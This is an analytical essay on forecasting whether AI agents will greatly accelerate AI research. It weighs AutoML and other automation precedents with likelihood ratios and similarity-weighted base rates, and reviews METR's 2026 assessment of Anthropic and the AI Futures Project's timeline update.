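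One of Lenat's conclusions still applies. He wrote that automated discovery works only in fields where a program can run or simulate experiments, and that a simulator limits what the program can find. A program with Newton's physics built into its simulator might rediscover Newton's laws but would never discover Einstein's. Small training runs play a similar role in AI research. An agent that tests its ideas only on small models will miss whatever appears only in large ones, as AutoML's searches did.

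### One technology in three fields

When a forecaster compares compilers with theorem provers, both the tool and the field differ, so it is hard to tell which explains the result. METR's August 2026 note on discovery rates largely avoids this problem because researchers in every field had access to much the same language models in 2026. Differences between fields must therefore come mostly from the fields themselves or from how people used the models. The comparison tests features such as the evaluator and the share of work left to people, but it reveals little about general investment, which was the same for every field.

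The discovery of security vulnerabilities sped up sharply. The last column of this table shows METR's counts for part of 2026, converted to a yearly rate.

| Software | Vulnerabilities in 2025 | In 2026 so far | Yearly rate compared with 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenSSL (encryption) | 6 | 39 by 5 August | 11 times |
| cURL (data transfer) | 9 | 36 by 24 June | 8 times |
| Firefox | 210 | 342 by 4 August | 2.8 times |
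| Microsoft products | 1,243 | 1,927 by 11 August | 2.5 times |

METR could confirm that AI had found 18 of the 39 vulnerabilities in OpenSSL, and another 9 came from groups that work with AI. Only 1.3 percent of Microsoft's 2026 entries credit AI. The number of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to exploit has grown much more slowly, so part of the increase may have little practical importance. However, exploitation often comes months or years after disclosure.

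Mathematics had accelerated somewhat by August. The number of new combinatorics papers rose from 377 in January to 743 in July, and AI had helped solve three problems from well-known older lists. METR called this weak evidence of acceleration, but the many solutions that djbinder had counted by early December were much clearer evidence.

METR's seven series on optimisation showed no clear change. They cover the two contests in training neural networks quickly and five older records. The chess program Stockfish has gained about 50 rating points a year since 2013, and the only change to its main code for which a language model is credited made it 0.6 percent faster. The last four yearly releases of Gurobi, a commercial program for scheduling and similar problems, brought speed-ups of 13, 8.6, 13.1 and 0.6 percent. Nobody had beaten the record in a long-running prize for text compression since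 October 2023.

One of the series that was flat in August no longer is. All the improvements to the matrix multiplication exponent after 2010 had lowered it by only 0.0024, and then OpenAI's method from October lowered it by about 0.12, or fifty times as much. This record depends on a proof, so it arguably should have been grouped with mathematics from the start. But it also shows that progress in a field may not stay flat just because it was flat in August.

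METR gives four candidate explanations for the differences:

1. Spending. People may have paid for far more AI work on security than on other problems. Anthropic alone offered up to $100 million in model credits for finding and fixing vulnerabilities.
2. Difficulty. Models may be better at some kinds of discovery than others, either because of how companies train them or because of the nature of the task.
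3. Disclosure. Companies may keep some discoveries secret, especially those that make AI cheaper to train.
4. Data quality. Where discoveries are hard to track, a real acceleration may not show up.

Secrecy is a plausible explanation for AI training methods but a poor one for Stockfish, whose code is public. Low spending can't explain everything either. METR quotes Jerry Tworek remarking on how little had come from the large amount of AI work put into the contest for training a small language model.

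Ease of testing, one of the seven features, is a surprisingly poor predictor of speedup here. A run in the CIFAR-10 contest takes about two seconds, and an automated system plays every new version of Stockfish 20,000 times against a fixed opponent. Few tests are easier to run or give clearer results. If easy tests were enough, progress on these records should have sped up as much as bug-finding did, but it did not.

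Security and mathematics both have a large stock of unclaimed results. A big program contains many undiscovered bugs, and finding one rarely makes the next much harder to find. Mathematicians had accumulated open problems for more than a century. A speed record, by contrast, is a single number that skilled people have already spent years trying to improve, and each improvement has to beat all the earlier ones. Lenat made a related point in 1983, when he advised choosing fields that people had explored as little as possible.

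The list should therefore also include how many results remain to be found. This is a property of the field rather than the tool, and it may explain more of METR's comparison than any of the original seven features. A test that needs few resources is still an advantage, but only when there are results left to find.

### Which field AI research resembles

AI research includes work of all three kinds. Finding mistakes in training code is a lot like finding vulnerabilities. Making a fixed training job run faster is the task that two of METR's flat series measure. Inventing a new training method takes original ideas, as mathematics does, but no program can prove that the method will work in a large model.

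*Why was cybersecurity automated before AI R&D* starts from Anthropic's 2026 statement that Claude Mythos Preview could beat all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, but was not close to replacing the company's research scientists and engineers. Security offers a very clear test, since an exploit either works or it doesn't. Anthropic engineers with no security training asked the model for an exploit in the evening and had a working one the next morning.

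But this contrast is between a task and a whole job. A reader commenting on the article imagines a specialist who only tracks down slow code. AI could take over that job entirely while companies still needed research engineers, who also weigh trade-offs and make larger design decisions. The commenter says the same is true of security, where AI has more or less solved finding exploits but not the rest of the profession. On this view, AI research may not be as far behind security as Anthropic's statement suggests, since AI has automated parts of both fields but neither as a whole.

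The optimisation records are the closest match for the pace of AI progress. Companies have worked on training efficiency for years, and each new gain adds to the earlier ones. *Slow takeoff for AI R&D, fast takeoff for everything else* argues that AI companies apply constant pressure to AI research tasks, because faster research helps them with everything else. If so, few easy gains should remain, and automation should advance more steadily in AI research than in fields that companies have neglected.

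The match is far from perfect. A contest fixes the task and the hardware, while a company can change its data, training methods and model size. Outsiders may also have weaker AI help than the companies' own staff. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, for example, it limited the public version's ability to assist with frontier language-model development. Evidence from inside one company looks quite different from the public records. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises METR's November assessment of Anthropic, which found capabilities improving roughly twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. The plausible range was 1.3 to 3 times, and AI probably accounted for most of the increase. Outsiders can't fully examine the basis for these findings because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR considered most informative.

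If the assessment is right, AI research has sped up more than we would expect from the optimisation records. In that case, either the companies are keeping their discoveries to themselves, as METR suggested in August, or most of the benefit comes from work that a contest with fixed rules leaves out.

### The case that generality breaks the analogies

Every precedent automated some tasks and left others to people, whose speed then limited overall progress. A sufficiently general agent could take over whichever task was the bottleneck. If so, the shared cause of the precedents' limits would disappear.

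John Storrs Hall developed an early version of this argument in *Self-improving AI* (2007), which discusses what some AI researchers called the bootstrap fallacy, the belief that a machine could keep improving itself without limit. They called it a fallacy because every attempt had failed. AM and EURISKO stalled, as did genetic programming, which evolves programs by random changes, and automatic programming faded as a research field. Programs that learned from experience couldn't learn outside a predefined area, and the more general ones "learned" only when people programmed them.

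Hall thought these failures showed only that the programs had been too narrow. An individual scientist has a limited memory and lifespan, but science as a whole has no obvious limit to what it can learn. If engineers can build a machine as intelligent as a person, they can build one that works like a whole scientific community. He compared the problem with self-reproduction. No factory has ever built a complete copy of itself, so someone who knew only factories might conclude that self-reproduction was impossible, yet living cells do it all the time.

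He also gave the opposing argument, that a practical learner can never be fully general. To learn quickly, a system must make strong assumptions about what it will find, and these restrict what it can learn. This argument looked more convincing in 2007 than it does now, when the same language models write software, find vulnerabilities and prove theorems.

The generality of language-model agents undermines many of the precedents' apparent lessons. AutoML's narrow search spaces and the compiler's inability to decide what a program should do are both weak reasons to doubt agents. But Hall's argument is about how far a self-improving system could eventually go, and a forecast with a deadline also depends on speed. A community of machines would have to wait for its experiments, just as a scientific community does.

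### The case that testing and judgement preserve them

METR points out that most sciences have no single number that shows whether work is good, so researchers rely on the judgement of their peers. AI research has many metrics, but they are imperfect measures of what developers want to know. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the capabilities most relevant to AI research are also becoming harder to measure. Evaluation may therefore become less reliable as models improve, which did not happen with compilers or proof checkers.

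The other difficulty is the cost of a reliable test. Suppose one idea in a hundred would improve a large model, and a small training run gives a promising result for 80 percent of the useful ideas and 10 percent of the useless ones. Out of 1,000 ideas, 8 useful and 99 useless ones pass, so finding the 8 takes 107 large runs. If agents come up with ten times as many ideas, the company needs ten times as many large runs, which it can't afford. In mathematics, a proof checker rejects every invalid proof, so more attempts produce more theorems.

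For now, people make many of the decisions about which of the 107 candidates deserve a large run. If an agent could reduce the share of useless ideas that pass from 10 to 1 percent, about 18 large runs would be enough instead of 107. The argument from costly tests is therefore strong against agents that only produce more ideas, but much weaker against agents that learn to choose well.

Large runs would cost money even for an agent with excellent judgement, and generality doesn't change their cost. This limit applies to any researcher, human or machine, and it applied to AutoML. It is the only feature in the scoring table on which AutoML matches agents, and it is the part of AutoML's record that a forecaster should take most seriously.

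## How much weight a modest AutoML payoff deserves

Agents and AutoML have almost nothing in common except tests that use a lot of resources, so AutoML's modest payoff should lower a forecast somewhat, though the reduction could be as small as two percentage points or as large as twenty.

A forecaster can quantify this weight in two simple ways. One is to ask how surprising AutoML's record would be if agents were going to succeed, which gives a likelihood ratio. The other is to count past successes and failures, with more similar cases counting more, which gives a weighted base rate. The inputs below illustrate how each calculation behaves and are not measured values.

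### How surprising a modest payoff is

Let H be the hypothesis that agents will at least triple the pace of AI progress by a set date. A tripling is harder to reach than the doubling in the forecast question, but it allows a comparison with a 2025 survey by METR and the Forecasting Research Institute, which asked about a similar outcome. Suppose a forecaster gives H a 30 percent chance before considering AutoML.

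AutoML's record matters only if AutoML and agents succeed or fail for the same reasons. Let s be the probability that they do. If the reasons are shared, a modest payoff from AutoML was very likely in a world where agents will disappoint, say 0.95, and less likely in a world where they will succeed, say 0.5. If the reasons are not shared, a modest payoff has the same probability in both worlds, say 0.85. That figure is high because AutoML took on so little of the work that even flawless automation would have made research only about 1.11 times as fast. Together, these assumptions give

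P(modest payoff if H is true) = 0.5s + 0.85(1 − s)

P(modest payoff if H is false) = 0.95s + 0.85(1 − s)

At s = 0.2, the two probabilities are 0.78 and 0.87, so the likelihood ratio is about 0.90. The forecaster's odds were 30 to 70, or 0.43. Multiplying them by 0.90 gives 0.38, or a probability of 28 percent. At s = 0.8, the probabilities are 0.57 and 0.93, the ratio is about 0.61, and the forecast falls to 21 percent. Even if the forecaster is certain that the reasons are shared, the forecast falls only to 18 percent.

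AutoML can't lower the forecast any further because a modest payoff was likely whether or not H is true. A large payoff would have been much more informative. At s = 0.8, its probability was 0.43 if H is true and 0.07 if H is false, so it would have raised the forecast from 30 to 72 percent. People who remember AutoML as a great disappointment are comparing it with what its practitioners hoped for in 2019 rather than with what was likely.

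The result depends most on the 0.5. If we raise it to 0.8, even s = 0.8 lowers the forecast only to 27 percent. If we reduce it to 0.2, the forecast drops to 13 percent. A forecaster who wants AutoML to count heavily therefore has to believe that it would probably have had a large payoff in any world where agents will. That is hard to believe of a tool that covered perhaps a tenth of the work, though architecture search could still have had a large payoff by discovering something as good as the Transformer. I don't think 0.5 is unreasonable, but it somewhat favors anyone arguing from AutoML's record.

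The calculation also uses the same s whether H is true or false, which is questionable. If agents do triple the pace of progress, they will probably do so partly because they escaped the limits that held AutoML back. With s at 0.2 if H is true and 0.8 if H is false, the likelihood ratio is 0.78 / 0.93, or 0.84, and the forecast falls to 26 percent.

The 30 percent also has to be what the forecaster would have said if nobody had tried AutoML. If AutoML's record has already lowered the estimate, applying the ratio would count that record twice.

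### Counting successes and failures

The weighted base rate starts from a problem that Gilboa, Lieberman and Schmeidler (2009), in *On the definition of objective probabilities by empirical similarity*, illustrate with a patient called Mary. Mary asks her doctor how likely an operation is to succeed. The doctor has records of many earlier operations, but those patients differed from Mary in age, weight, blood pressure and so on. If the doctor counts only identical patients, there are none. If the doctor counts everyone equally, the figure includes people who are nothing like her. Gilboa and colleagues propose counting everyone but giving similar patients more weight:

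estimate = sum of (weight × outcome) / sum of weights

The outcome is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. Billot, Gilboa and colleagues (2005), in *Probabilities as Similarity-Weighted Frequencies*, derived a formula of this type from two main conditions. The order of the cases must not matter, and the belief someone forms from two sets of cases together must lie between the beliefs they would form from each set alone.

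Billot and colleagues warn that the formula may be unreasonable when there are very few cases. With a single case, the estimate is either 0 or 100 percent, so a forecaster who considered only AutoML would have to call H impossible. A common remedy is to add one imagined success and one imagined failure:

estimate = (1 + weighted successes) / (2 + total weight of real cases)

Without any real cases, this gives 50 percent. The table shows the results when the forecaster adds the precedents. In every row except the first, AutoML has a weight of 0.5 and the other three each have a weight of 0.3.

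| Cases and how the forecaster classifies them | Calculation | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| AutoML alone, at full weight, as a failure | 1 / 3 | 33% |
| AutoML and theorem proving as failures, compilers and EDA as successes | 1.6 / 3.4 | 47% |
| The same, but theorem proving as a success | 1.9 / 3.4 | 56% |
| AutoML, theorem proving and EDA as failures, compilers as a success | 1.3 / 3.4 | 38% |
| All four as failures | 1 / 3.4 | 29% |

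A forecaster who looks only at AutoML gets 33 percent, and one who looks at all four precedents can get 47 percent. The 56 percent in the third row is a mistake because it relies on language models' proofs, which belong with the direct evidence about agents.

### What counts as a success

Reclassifying compilers and EDA lowers the estimate from 47 to 29 percent, a bigger change than adjusting AutoML's weight could produce. With the other precedents as in the second row, ignoring AutoML gives 55 percent and counting it fully gives 41.

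H is about the pace of progress, so compilers and EDA don't count as successes just because they made people several times as productive. Transistor density was already doubling every two years before engineers had design software, so EDA fails a test that requires the pace to triple. Nobody knows how much faster software improved because of compilers, but even a fivefold labour uplift gives only a 2.4-fold speed-up under Greenblatt's formula.

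So the 47 percent estimates the chance that a tool for automating technical work greatly increases its users' output, not the chance of H. For H, a strict forecaster would classify EDA as a failure and leave compilers out for lack of data, which gives 1 / 3.1, or 32 percent. This is close to the 30 percent in the likelihood-ratio calculation, but the agreement means very little because the two imagined cases have a combined weight of 2 and the three real ones only 1.1.

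The forecaster also has to decide what counts as one case. Gilboa and colleagues give the example of an investor who wants to know the chance of a war in the Middle East next year. He could count years, longer periods, or wars, and each choice gives a different frequency. The precedents have the same problem. Someone could split AutoML into the tuning of settings, architecture search and the search for optimizers, with a weight of 0.5 for each, which would lower the estimate in the second row from 47 to 36 percent. An opponent could leave AutoML whole and split EDA into synthesis, placement and routing, with a weight of 0.3 for each, which would raise the estimate to 55 percent. The forecaster can prevent this by setting a total weight for each precedent before dividing it among the parts.

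A weighted average also can't capture a trend. AutoML covered a narrow range of tasks and disappointed, while compilers covered a wider range and did better. Someone who considers both may conclude that breadth matters and become more optimistic about agents than either precedent alone would make them. This violates the condition that the combined belief lies between the separate ones. Billot and colleagues acknowledge that the condition is implausible when people learn from the cases which similarities are important. However, four cases are too few to establish a trend.

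### Four related cases

Adding up cases makes most sense when the cases are independent, as those of Mary's fellow patients more or less are. George's wars are not independent, because each one changes the conditions for the next. Gilboa and colleagues think simple frequencies may be completely misleading in a case like his, and they know of no method that would give him an objective probability.

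The four precedents (compilers, design software, theorem provers and AutoML) are not independent. Programmers used compilers to build the other three, and chip companies used theorem provers to check their designs. All four fields benefited from the same rapid improvement in computers, and until recently all of them relied on experts to write the rules or list the options by hand. If that reliance explains why both AutoML and the old theorem provers did so little, their two failures should count as little more than one observation.

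Statisticians have a standard correction for related cases. If n cases have an average correlation of ρ, they are worth about as much as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, four precedents are worth 4 / 2.5, or 1.6. The correction matters most when the cases agree. If all four had failed and each counted fully, the weighted base rate would be 1 / 6, or 17 percent. Treating them as 1.6 failures raises it to 1 / 3.6, or 28 percent. For the mixed record in the second row of the table, the correction changes the estimate only from 47 to 48 percent, because it shrinks the successes and failures together.

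Using likelihood ratios can also lead a forecaster to count related evidence twice. Suppose a forecaster assigns a ratio of 0.61 to both AutoML and the old theorem provers. Multiplying by both takes a 30 percent forecast down to 14 percent. But if the two fields failed for exactly the same reason, the theorem provers add no evidence about agents beyond what AutoML already gave. Their ratio should then be 1, and the forecast should stay at the 21 percent that AutoML alone implies. The right ratio is probably between 0.61 and 1, because theorem provers were held back by searches that grew explosively, while AutoML was held back more by the compute its tests required.

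### Where the starting point comes from

One imagined success and one imagined failure give H a 50 percent chance before the forecaster has looked at any evidence, so they are not a neutral starting point. In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, Davidson (2021) examines this problem in detail for a different forecast, the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a human and at no greater cost. The method uses only how long people have been trying to build AGI, how much labour and compute they have put in, and the fact that they had not succeeded by 2020. It deliberately ignores how close current systems seem to be.

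Davidson first treats each year since 1956 as a failed attempt to build AGI. Adding one imagined success and one imagined failure to the 64 failed years gives a 1 in 66 chance of success in the next year, and about a 20 percent chance by 2036. But the same rule implies that researchers in 1956 had a 50 percent chance of building AGI in their first year and a 91 percent chance within ten years. This is far too optimistic for an ambitious research project, and it makes the later estimates too optimistic as well.

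Davidson's remedy is to choose the chance of success in the first year from reference classes.

| Reference class | Chance of success in the first year | How informative Davidson finds it |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build | Above 1 in 3,000; cautious estimate 1 in 300 | Most informative |
| Technologies that transformed work and society | Below 1 in 130 | Somewhat informative |
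| High-impact technologies that fields were trying to build in 2020 | Below 1 in 100 | Weakly informative |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | About 1 in 170 | Least informative |

Davidson combines these by judgement and settles on about 1 in 300, with a plausible range from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100. The central figure gives a 4 percent chance of AGI by 2036. That chance rises to 8 percent if a trial is a given increase in researchers' total work instead of a year, and to 15 percent if it is a given increase in compute, because both were growing quickly. Davidson combines these versions into an overall estimate of 8 percent, and other reasonable inputs give 1 to 18 percent.

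These figures concern AGI, so we can't compare them directly with a forecast for H. The more useful finding is that failures matter little once the starting probability is sensible, because someone who never expected quick success learns little from its absence. If the chance of success in the first year is 1 in N, and we assume one imagined success, the chance falls to 1 in (N + n) after n failures. Starting from 1 in 2, 64 failures reduce it to 1 in 66. Starting from 1 in 300, they reduce it only to 1 in 364, or by less than a fifth. The likelihood ratio gives the same result for AutoML.

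The weighted base rate needs a similar correction. A forecaster who believes that H has a 30 percent chance before considering the precedents can replace the two imagined cases with 0.6 of a success and 1.4 failures. AutoML alone, at full weight, then gives 20 percent instead of 33, and the mixed record of all four gives 35 instead of 47. The forecaster could also take the starting point from a broader class. Freitas-Groff estimated how often inventions that looked potentially transformative beforehand turned out to be so, and got a weighted average of about 14 percent. With that starting point, AutoML alone gives 9 percent and the mixed record gives 26. Which inventions belong in that class is a matter of opinion, but other people can argue about the list, which they can't do with the 50 percent starting point because it isn't based on one.

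Davidson acknowledges that the method leaves out how close researchers are to the goal, which some people consider the most important evidence. In 2021 this omission made the near-term estimates too high, since the best systems then were far from AGI. By late 2026 it more likely makes them too low. A review of the field, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), still finds the approach a valuable check, because more detailed models may all share the same errors.

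The class of mathematical conjectures shows how badly such a check can fail, even though its data were the best of the four. If 1 in 170 conjectures is solved each year, a hundred open problems should produce about 0.3 solutions in six months, but djbinder counted 32 in late 2026. The two lists of problems differ, though that can't explain a hundredfold gap. The old rate measured how often people solved conjectures without language models.

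### Converting one method into the other

Even from the same starting point, the two methods treat AutoML differently. A likelihood ratio depends on how surprising the modest payoff was, while the weighted base rate counts it as a failure with some weight w, whether or not anyone should have expected it. Starting from one imagined success and one imagined failure, adding that failure changes the odds of success from 1 to 1 / (1 + w), the same effect as a likelihood ratio of 1 / (1 + w).

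| Probability of shared reasons (s) | Likelihood ratio | Forecast, starting from 30% | Equivalent weight for AutoML |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 30% | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.90 | 28% | 0.12 |
| 0.4 | 0.80 | 25% | 0.25 |
| 0.8 | 0.61 | 21% | 0.63 |
| 1 | 0.53 | 18% | 0.90 |

As the last column shows, a weight of 0.5 has the same effect as an s of nearly 0.7, which means believing that AutoML and agents will probably succeed or fail for the same reasons. A forecaster might choose 0.5 as a moderate weight for a precedent that is similar in some ways and different in others, without intending to assume that much. One who thinks the chance that they share those reasons is only 0.2 should give AutoML a weight of about 0.12.

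For this reason, the likelihood ratio works better for a single precedent with a known weakness. The forecaster has to say why AutoML's result should carry over to agents, and how likely that result was anyway. The weighted base rate is easier to use with many cases, and it keeps people from leaving out the ones that don't suit them. But with only four cases, the estimate depends mostly on the imagined cases and the definition of success.

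### What forecasters said in 2025

In their pilot survey, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute questioned 8 people with experience of AI research or AI forecasting, whom they called experts, and 10 superforecasters, who are generalists with excellent records in forecasting tournaments. They asked whether AI would progress as much in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. They measured progress in effective compute, which accounts for both larger computers and better algorithms. If a new model uses twice as much compute and its algorithms need half as much for the same performance, effective compute has grown fourfold.

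The experts' median answer was 20 percent and the superforecasters' was 8 percent. H should be less likely than the event in the survey, because a tripling due to extra compute would also count as that event, although both groups thought compute itself was unlikely to speed up that much.

AutoML can't explain the whole gap between the groups. Moving from the experts' 20 percent to the superforecasters' 8 percent takes a likelihood ratio of 0.35, but with the illustrative inputs, the strongest possible ratio for AutoML is 0.53. Even if the experts had ignored AutoML and the superforecasters had treated it as the same technology as agents, the superforecasters' forecast would have been about 12 percent.

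In follow-up questions, the superforecasters and experts gave new forecasts on the assumption that AI systems did better than human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month. The superforecasters' median rose from 8 to 18 percent, while the experts' hardly moved, to 20.5 percent. Much of the original disagreement was therefore about whether AI would become that good at research. Anyone who held both of the superforecasters' median views could give AI at most a 44 percent chance (8 / 18) of doing so.

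Another question asked forecasters to assume that a panel of experts had agreed that AI could replace human researchers. Under that assumption, the expert forecasters thought a threefold acceleration more likely than not, but some superforecasters remained much more sceptical. So the experts saw a big difference between AI that completes long projects and AI that leaves no work for people, as Amdahl's law would suggest. The two groups also disagreed about the consequences. For four extreme events, such as world energy use doubling or halving within a year, the superforecasters' medians were all below 0.5 percent and the experts' were all above 18 percent. The groups still disagreed when they assumed a threefold acceleration.

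The groups' answers about RE-Bench, a set of research tasks that take about a day and have clear scores, bear more directly on AutoML. Both groups said they would learn little if AI beat humans on these tasks. Many of them expected that to happen by 2027 anyway, and this expectation is no reason to ignore AutoML. But one participant also doubted that the benchmark captured much of AI research, since it seemed to leave out novelty and open-ended planning. By that reasoning, a disappointing result on narrow, well-scored tasks shouldn't lower a forecast much either.

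Eighteen people are far too few to represent any larger group. Only one of the experts had a doctorate in computer science, participants seem to have interpreted some of the definitions differently, and their answers to several questions differed by several orders of magnitude. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) still cites the 20 and 8 percent figures as evidence of how experts disagree, which shows how little other data there is.

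Later results favour the higher figure, at least slightly. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened and found that superforecasters underestimated progress the most, while AI experts underestimated it less. For example, superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion in combined annualised revenue by the end of 2026, and the companies passed that by July. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes a larger survey from late 2025. The two groups mostly agreed, but where they differed, the experts expected more progress. The experts' median forecast for a hard programming benchmark was 14 percent in 2026 and 33 percent by the end of 2030. A model reached 33 percent soon after the survey closed, although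 this meant solving only 5 of 15 problems.

These were mostly forecasts of how good AI would be by a certain date, and people can underestimate that without underestimating the chance of a sudden tripling in pace. Todd also notes that most forecasters were right not to expect large effects on GDP and employment by now. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) infer from METR's November estimate that AI was speeding up progress at Anthropic by a factor of about 1.7. That is well short of a tripling, but much more than they had expected.

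### When AutoML should count heavily

A large weight makes sense for anyone who believes that agents are the same kind of tool as AutoML. The more relaxed observers whom Toner and colleagues describe come close to this view. If it is right, s is close to 1, and a forecast of 30 percent should fall to around 18. But someone who holds this view can't also argue that agents will transform research because they are completely unlike earlier tools.

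The question may also be narrower than H. Suppose it is whether agents will find a new architecture that halves the cost of training a leading model by the end of next year, while people choose the problem and the agents test ideas in small runs. AutoML researchers spent years on nearly this task. If small runs were a good way to find such an architecture, they would probably have found one, so a modest payoff might have a probability of only 0.2 if the answer is yes, against 0.95 if it is no. A forecast of 30 percent would then fall to 8 percent. AutoML deserves almost no weight if the question is whether agents will take over the debugging of training code, because AutoML researchers never attempted that.

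H lies between these two questions. Agents could speed up research a great deal by doing the engineering alone, but sustaining a threefold pace would probably also take a steady supply of ideas that work in large models. *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists two obstacles that tests of research ability don't capture: ambiguous goals and the long wait to learn whether a change to an algorithm helped. People always gave AutoML a score to improve, so its record contains no evidence about how well machines handle ambiguous goals. AutoML did face slow feedback, and since that is the main thing it shares with agents, an s of 0.2 to 0.4 seems about right for H. That would lower a forecast of 30 percent to between 25 and 28 percent.

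The best reason to change that range would be evidence about whether agents' discoveries still help at larger scale. If a company tested a few dozen of its agents' improvements at ten and a hundred times the original compute and most of the gains shrank as Lion's and Primer's did, s should rise towards 0.8. If most of the gains persisted, AutoML's record would barely matter to the forecast.

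## Combining the precedents with direct evidence from language-model agents

AutoML's record lowers an illustrative forecast of 30 percent to 28 or 21 percent, depending on how much AutoML has in common with agents. Evidence published in November 2026 could raise the same forecast by more than 30 points. After eleven weeks of access to Anthropic's data and staff, METR estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. But much of the evidence for that estimate is secret, and direct tests of agents as researchers have given mixed results. How far the forecast should rise therefore depends on how likely METR's estimate is to be wrong.

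### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's team, equal to about two and a half full-time people, worked on the assessment from August 12 to October 29, 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that they held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI usage. The data covered models that Anthropic had not released, which can speed up research inside a company months before the public sees them. METR did not test those models, and *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) notes that it neither asked for nor received access to them. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment from AI companies, though the companies give it free use of their models.

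The doubled pace, with its plausible range of 1.3 to 3, applies only to well-specified tasks, those with a clear right answer or score. The main published measurement is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores into one number. Since October 2025, the index has risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the scores give ratios from 1.1 to 2.9.

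When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell from 1.9 to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the acceleration, or that other companies may tune their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic does, in which case 1.9 would be the better guide to Anthropic. Either way, a forecaster of general AI progress should give the 1.4 a lot of weight because it covers all developers.

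METR guesses that AI causes most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80 percent. It is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, but thinks factors other than AI helped start it in late 2025. Agents could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on their own, although researchers saw "signs of life".

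Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR could state its general conclusions freely, but not its estimates of algorithmic progress or details about bottlenecks. METR also acknowledges that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. So outsiders can discuss the benchmark figures, but they can't check the evidence on which METR mainly based its conclusion.

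Secrecy doesn't necessarily make the estimate too high, because a public report can sound less dramatic than the evidence behind it. This happened in August, when Anthropic's public report said that AI was not yet speeding up the company's research by a factor of 2. According to Brinsa, the private version had a central estimate just below 2, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

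### How much of the acceleration came from AI

A forecast about agents needs AI's contribution rather than the overall acceleration. A simple way to separate them is to divide the acceleration on a log scale:

AI's effect = overall acceleration^(AI's share)

With a doubled pace and a share of 80 percent, AI's effect is 2^0.8, or about 1.74. This result changes considerably with both inputs.

| Overall acceleration | AI's share | AI's effect on the pace |
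|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 80% | 2.4 |
| 2.0 | 80% | 1.7 |
| 2.0 | 50% | 1.4 |
| 1.4 | 80% | 1.3 |
| 1.3 | 80% | 1.2 |

The share may be the weakest number in the assessment, because METR calls it a guess and Anthropic redacted much of the reasoning. Tadepalli (2026) argues in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that the share is less than half. METR had ruled out faster growth in training compute, but a company also needs compute to test ideas. If AI helps researchers come up with more ideas, Anthropic has a strong incentive to buy more compute to test them.

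Greenblatt's formula, which Tadepalli also uses, shows how much this matters. If AI doubles researchers' output and the company doubles its experimental compute to match, research goes twice as fast. Without the extra compute, it would go 2^0.55, or 1.46, times as fast, so AI labour accounts for only 46 percent of the increase.

Whether to credit AI with the other 54 percent depends on the question. If the company bought the compute because its researchers had become more productive, AI indirectly caused the whole increase. But the forecast form counts only acceleration that extra compute does not explain, so the lower share is right here. The distinction also matters for the future, because a company can't double its experimental compute every time its agents improve.

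Benchmark trends have also become steeper before for reasons that had little to do with AI doing research. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that models trained to reason at length before answering improved about two to three times as fast as other models on three of four measures. People designed those models to reason this way, trained them with more reinforcement learning, and had them use more compute for each answer. If Anthropic found a similarly useful training method in late 2025, its models' scores could have risen faster even if its researchers had used no AI.

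METR knew about such alternatives and had evidence the public lacks, so its guess of 80 percent deserves more weight than an outsider's. But a forecaster should also consider shares near 50 percent, where AI's effect would be only about 1.4.

### The AI Futures Project's update

The AI Futures Project wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and becomes superhuman within a few years. Lifland and colleagues at the project took METR's two central figures to mean that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. In their scenario, the speedup does not get that large until five months later.

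Their own forecasting model, which they had updated less than three months earlier, had implied that it was very unlikely. Each of them had run the model with their own assumptions, and even the most aggressive version, Daniel Kokotajlo's, gave less than a 4 percent chance that AI would be speeding up progress at least 1.7-fold in November 2026.

The project mainly forecasts when what it calls a Superhuman AI Researcher will arrive. This is roughly the point at which a company would choose to keep only its automated researchers over employing the best human researchers in the world without AI. Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, had given it a 50 percent chance of arriving before 2029. The update's authors all now think it will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow progress. They also give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to do all white-collar work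 will exist before 2028.

The update uses several methods, and the dates are fairly close together.

| Method | Date of a Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| The project's model, keeping only simulations with a 1.7-fold effect | February 2027 |
| Extending the recent trend in research taste, the skill of choosing good experiments | July or September 2027 |
| Extending the growth in AI's effect per point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
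| Extending Anthropic's figures on how much of its research is automated | Late 2027 |
| Extending the labour uplift that staff report | Mid-2028 |

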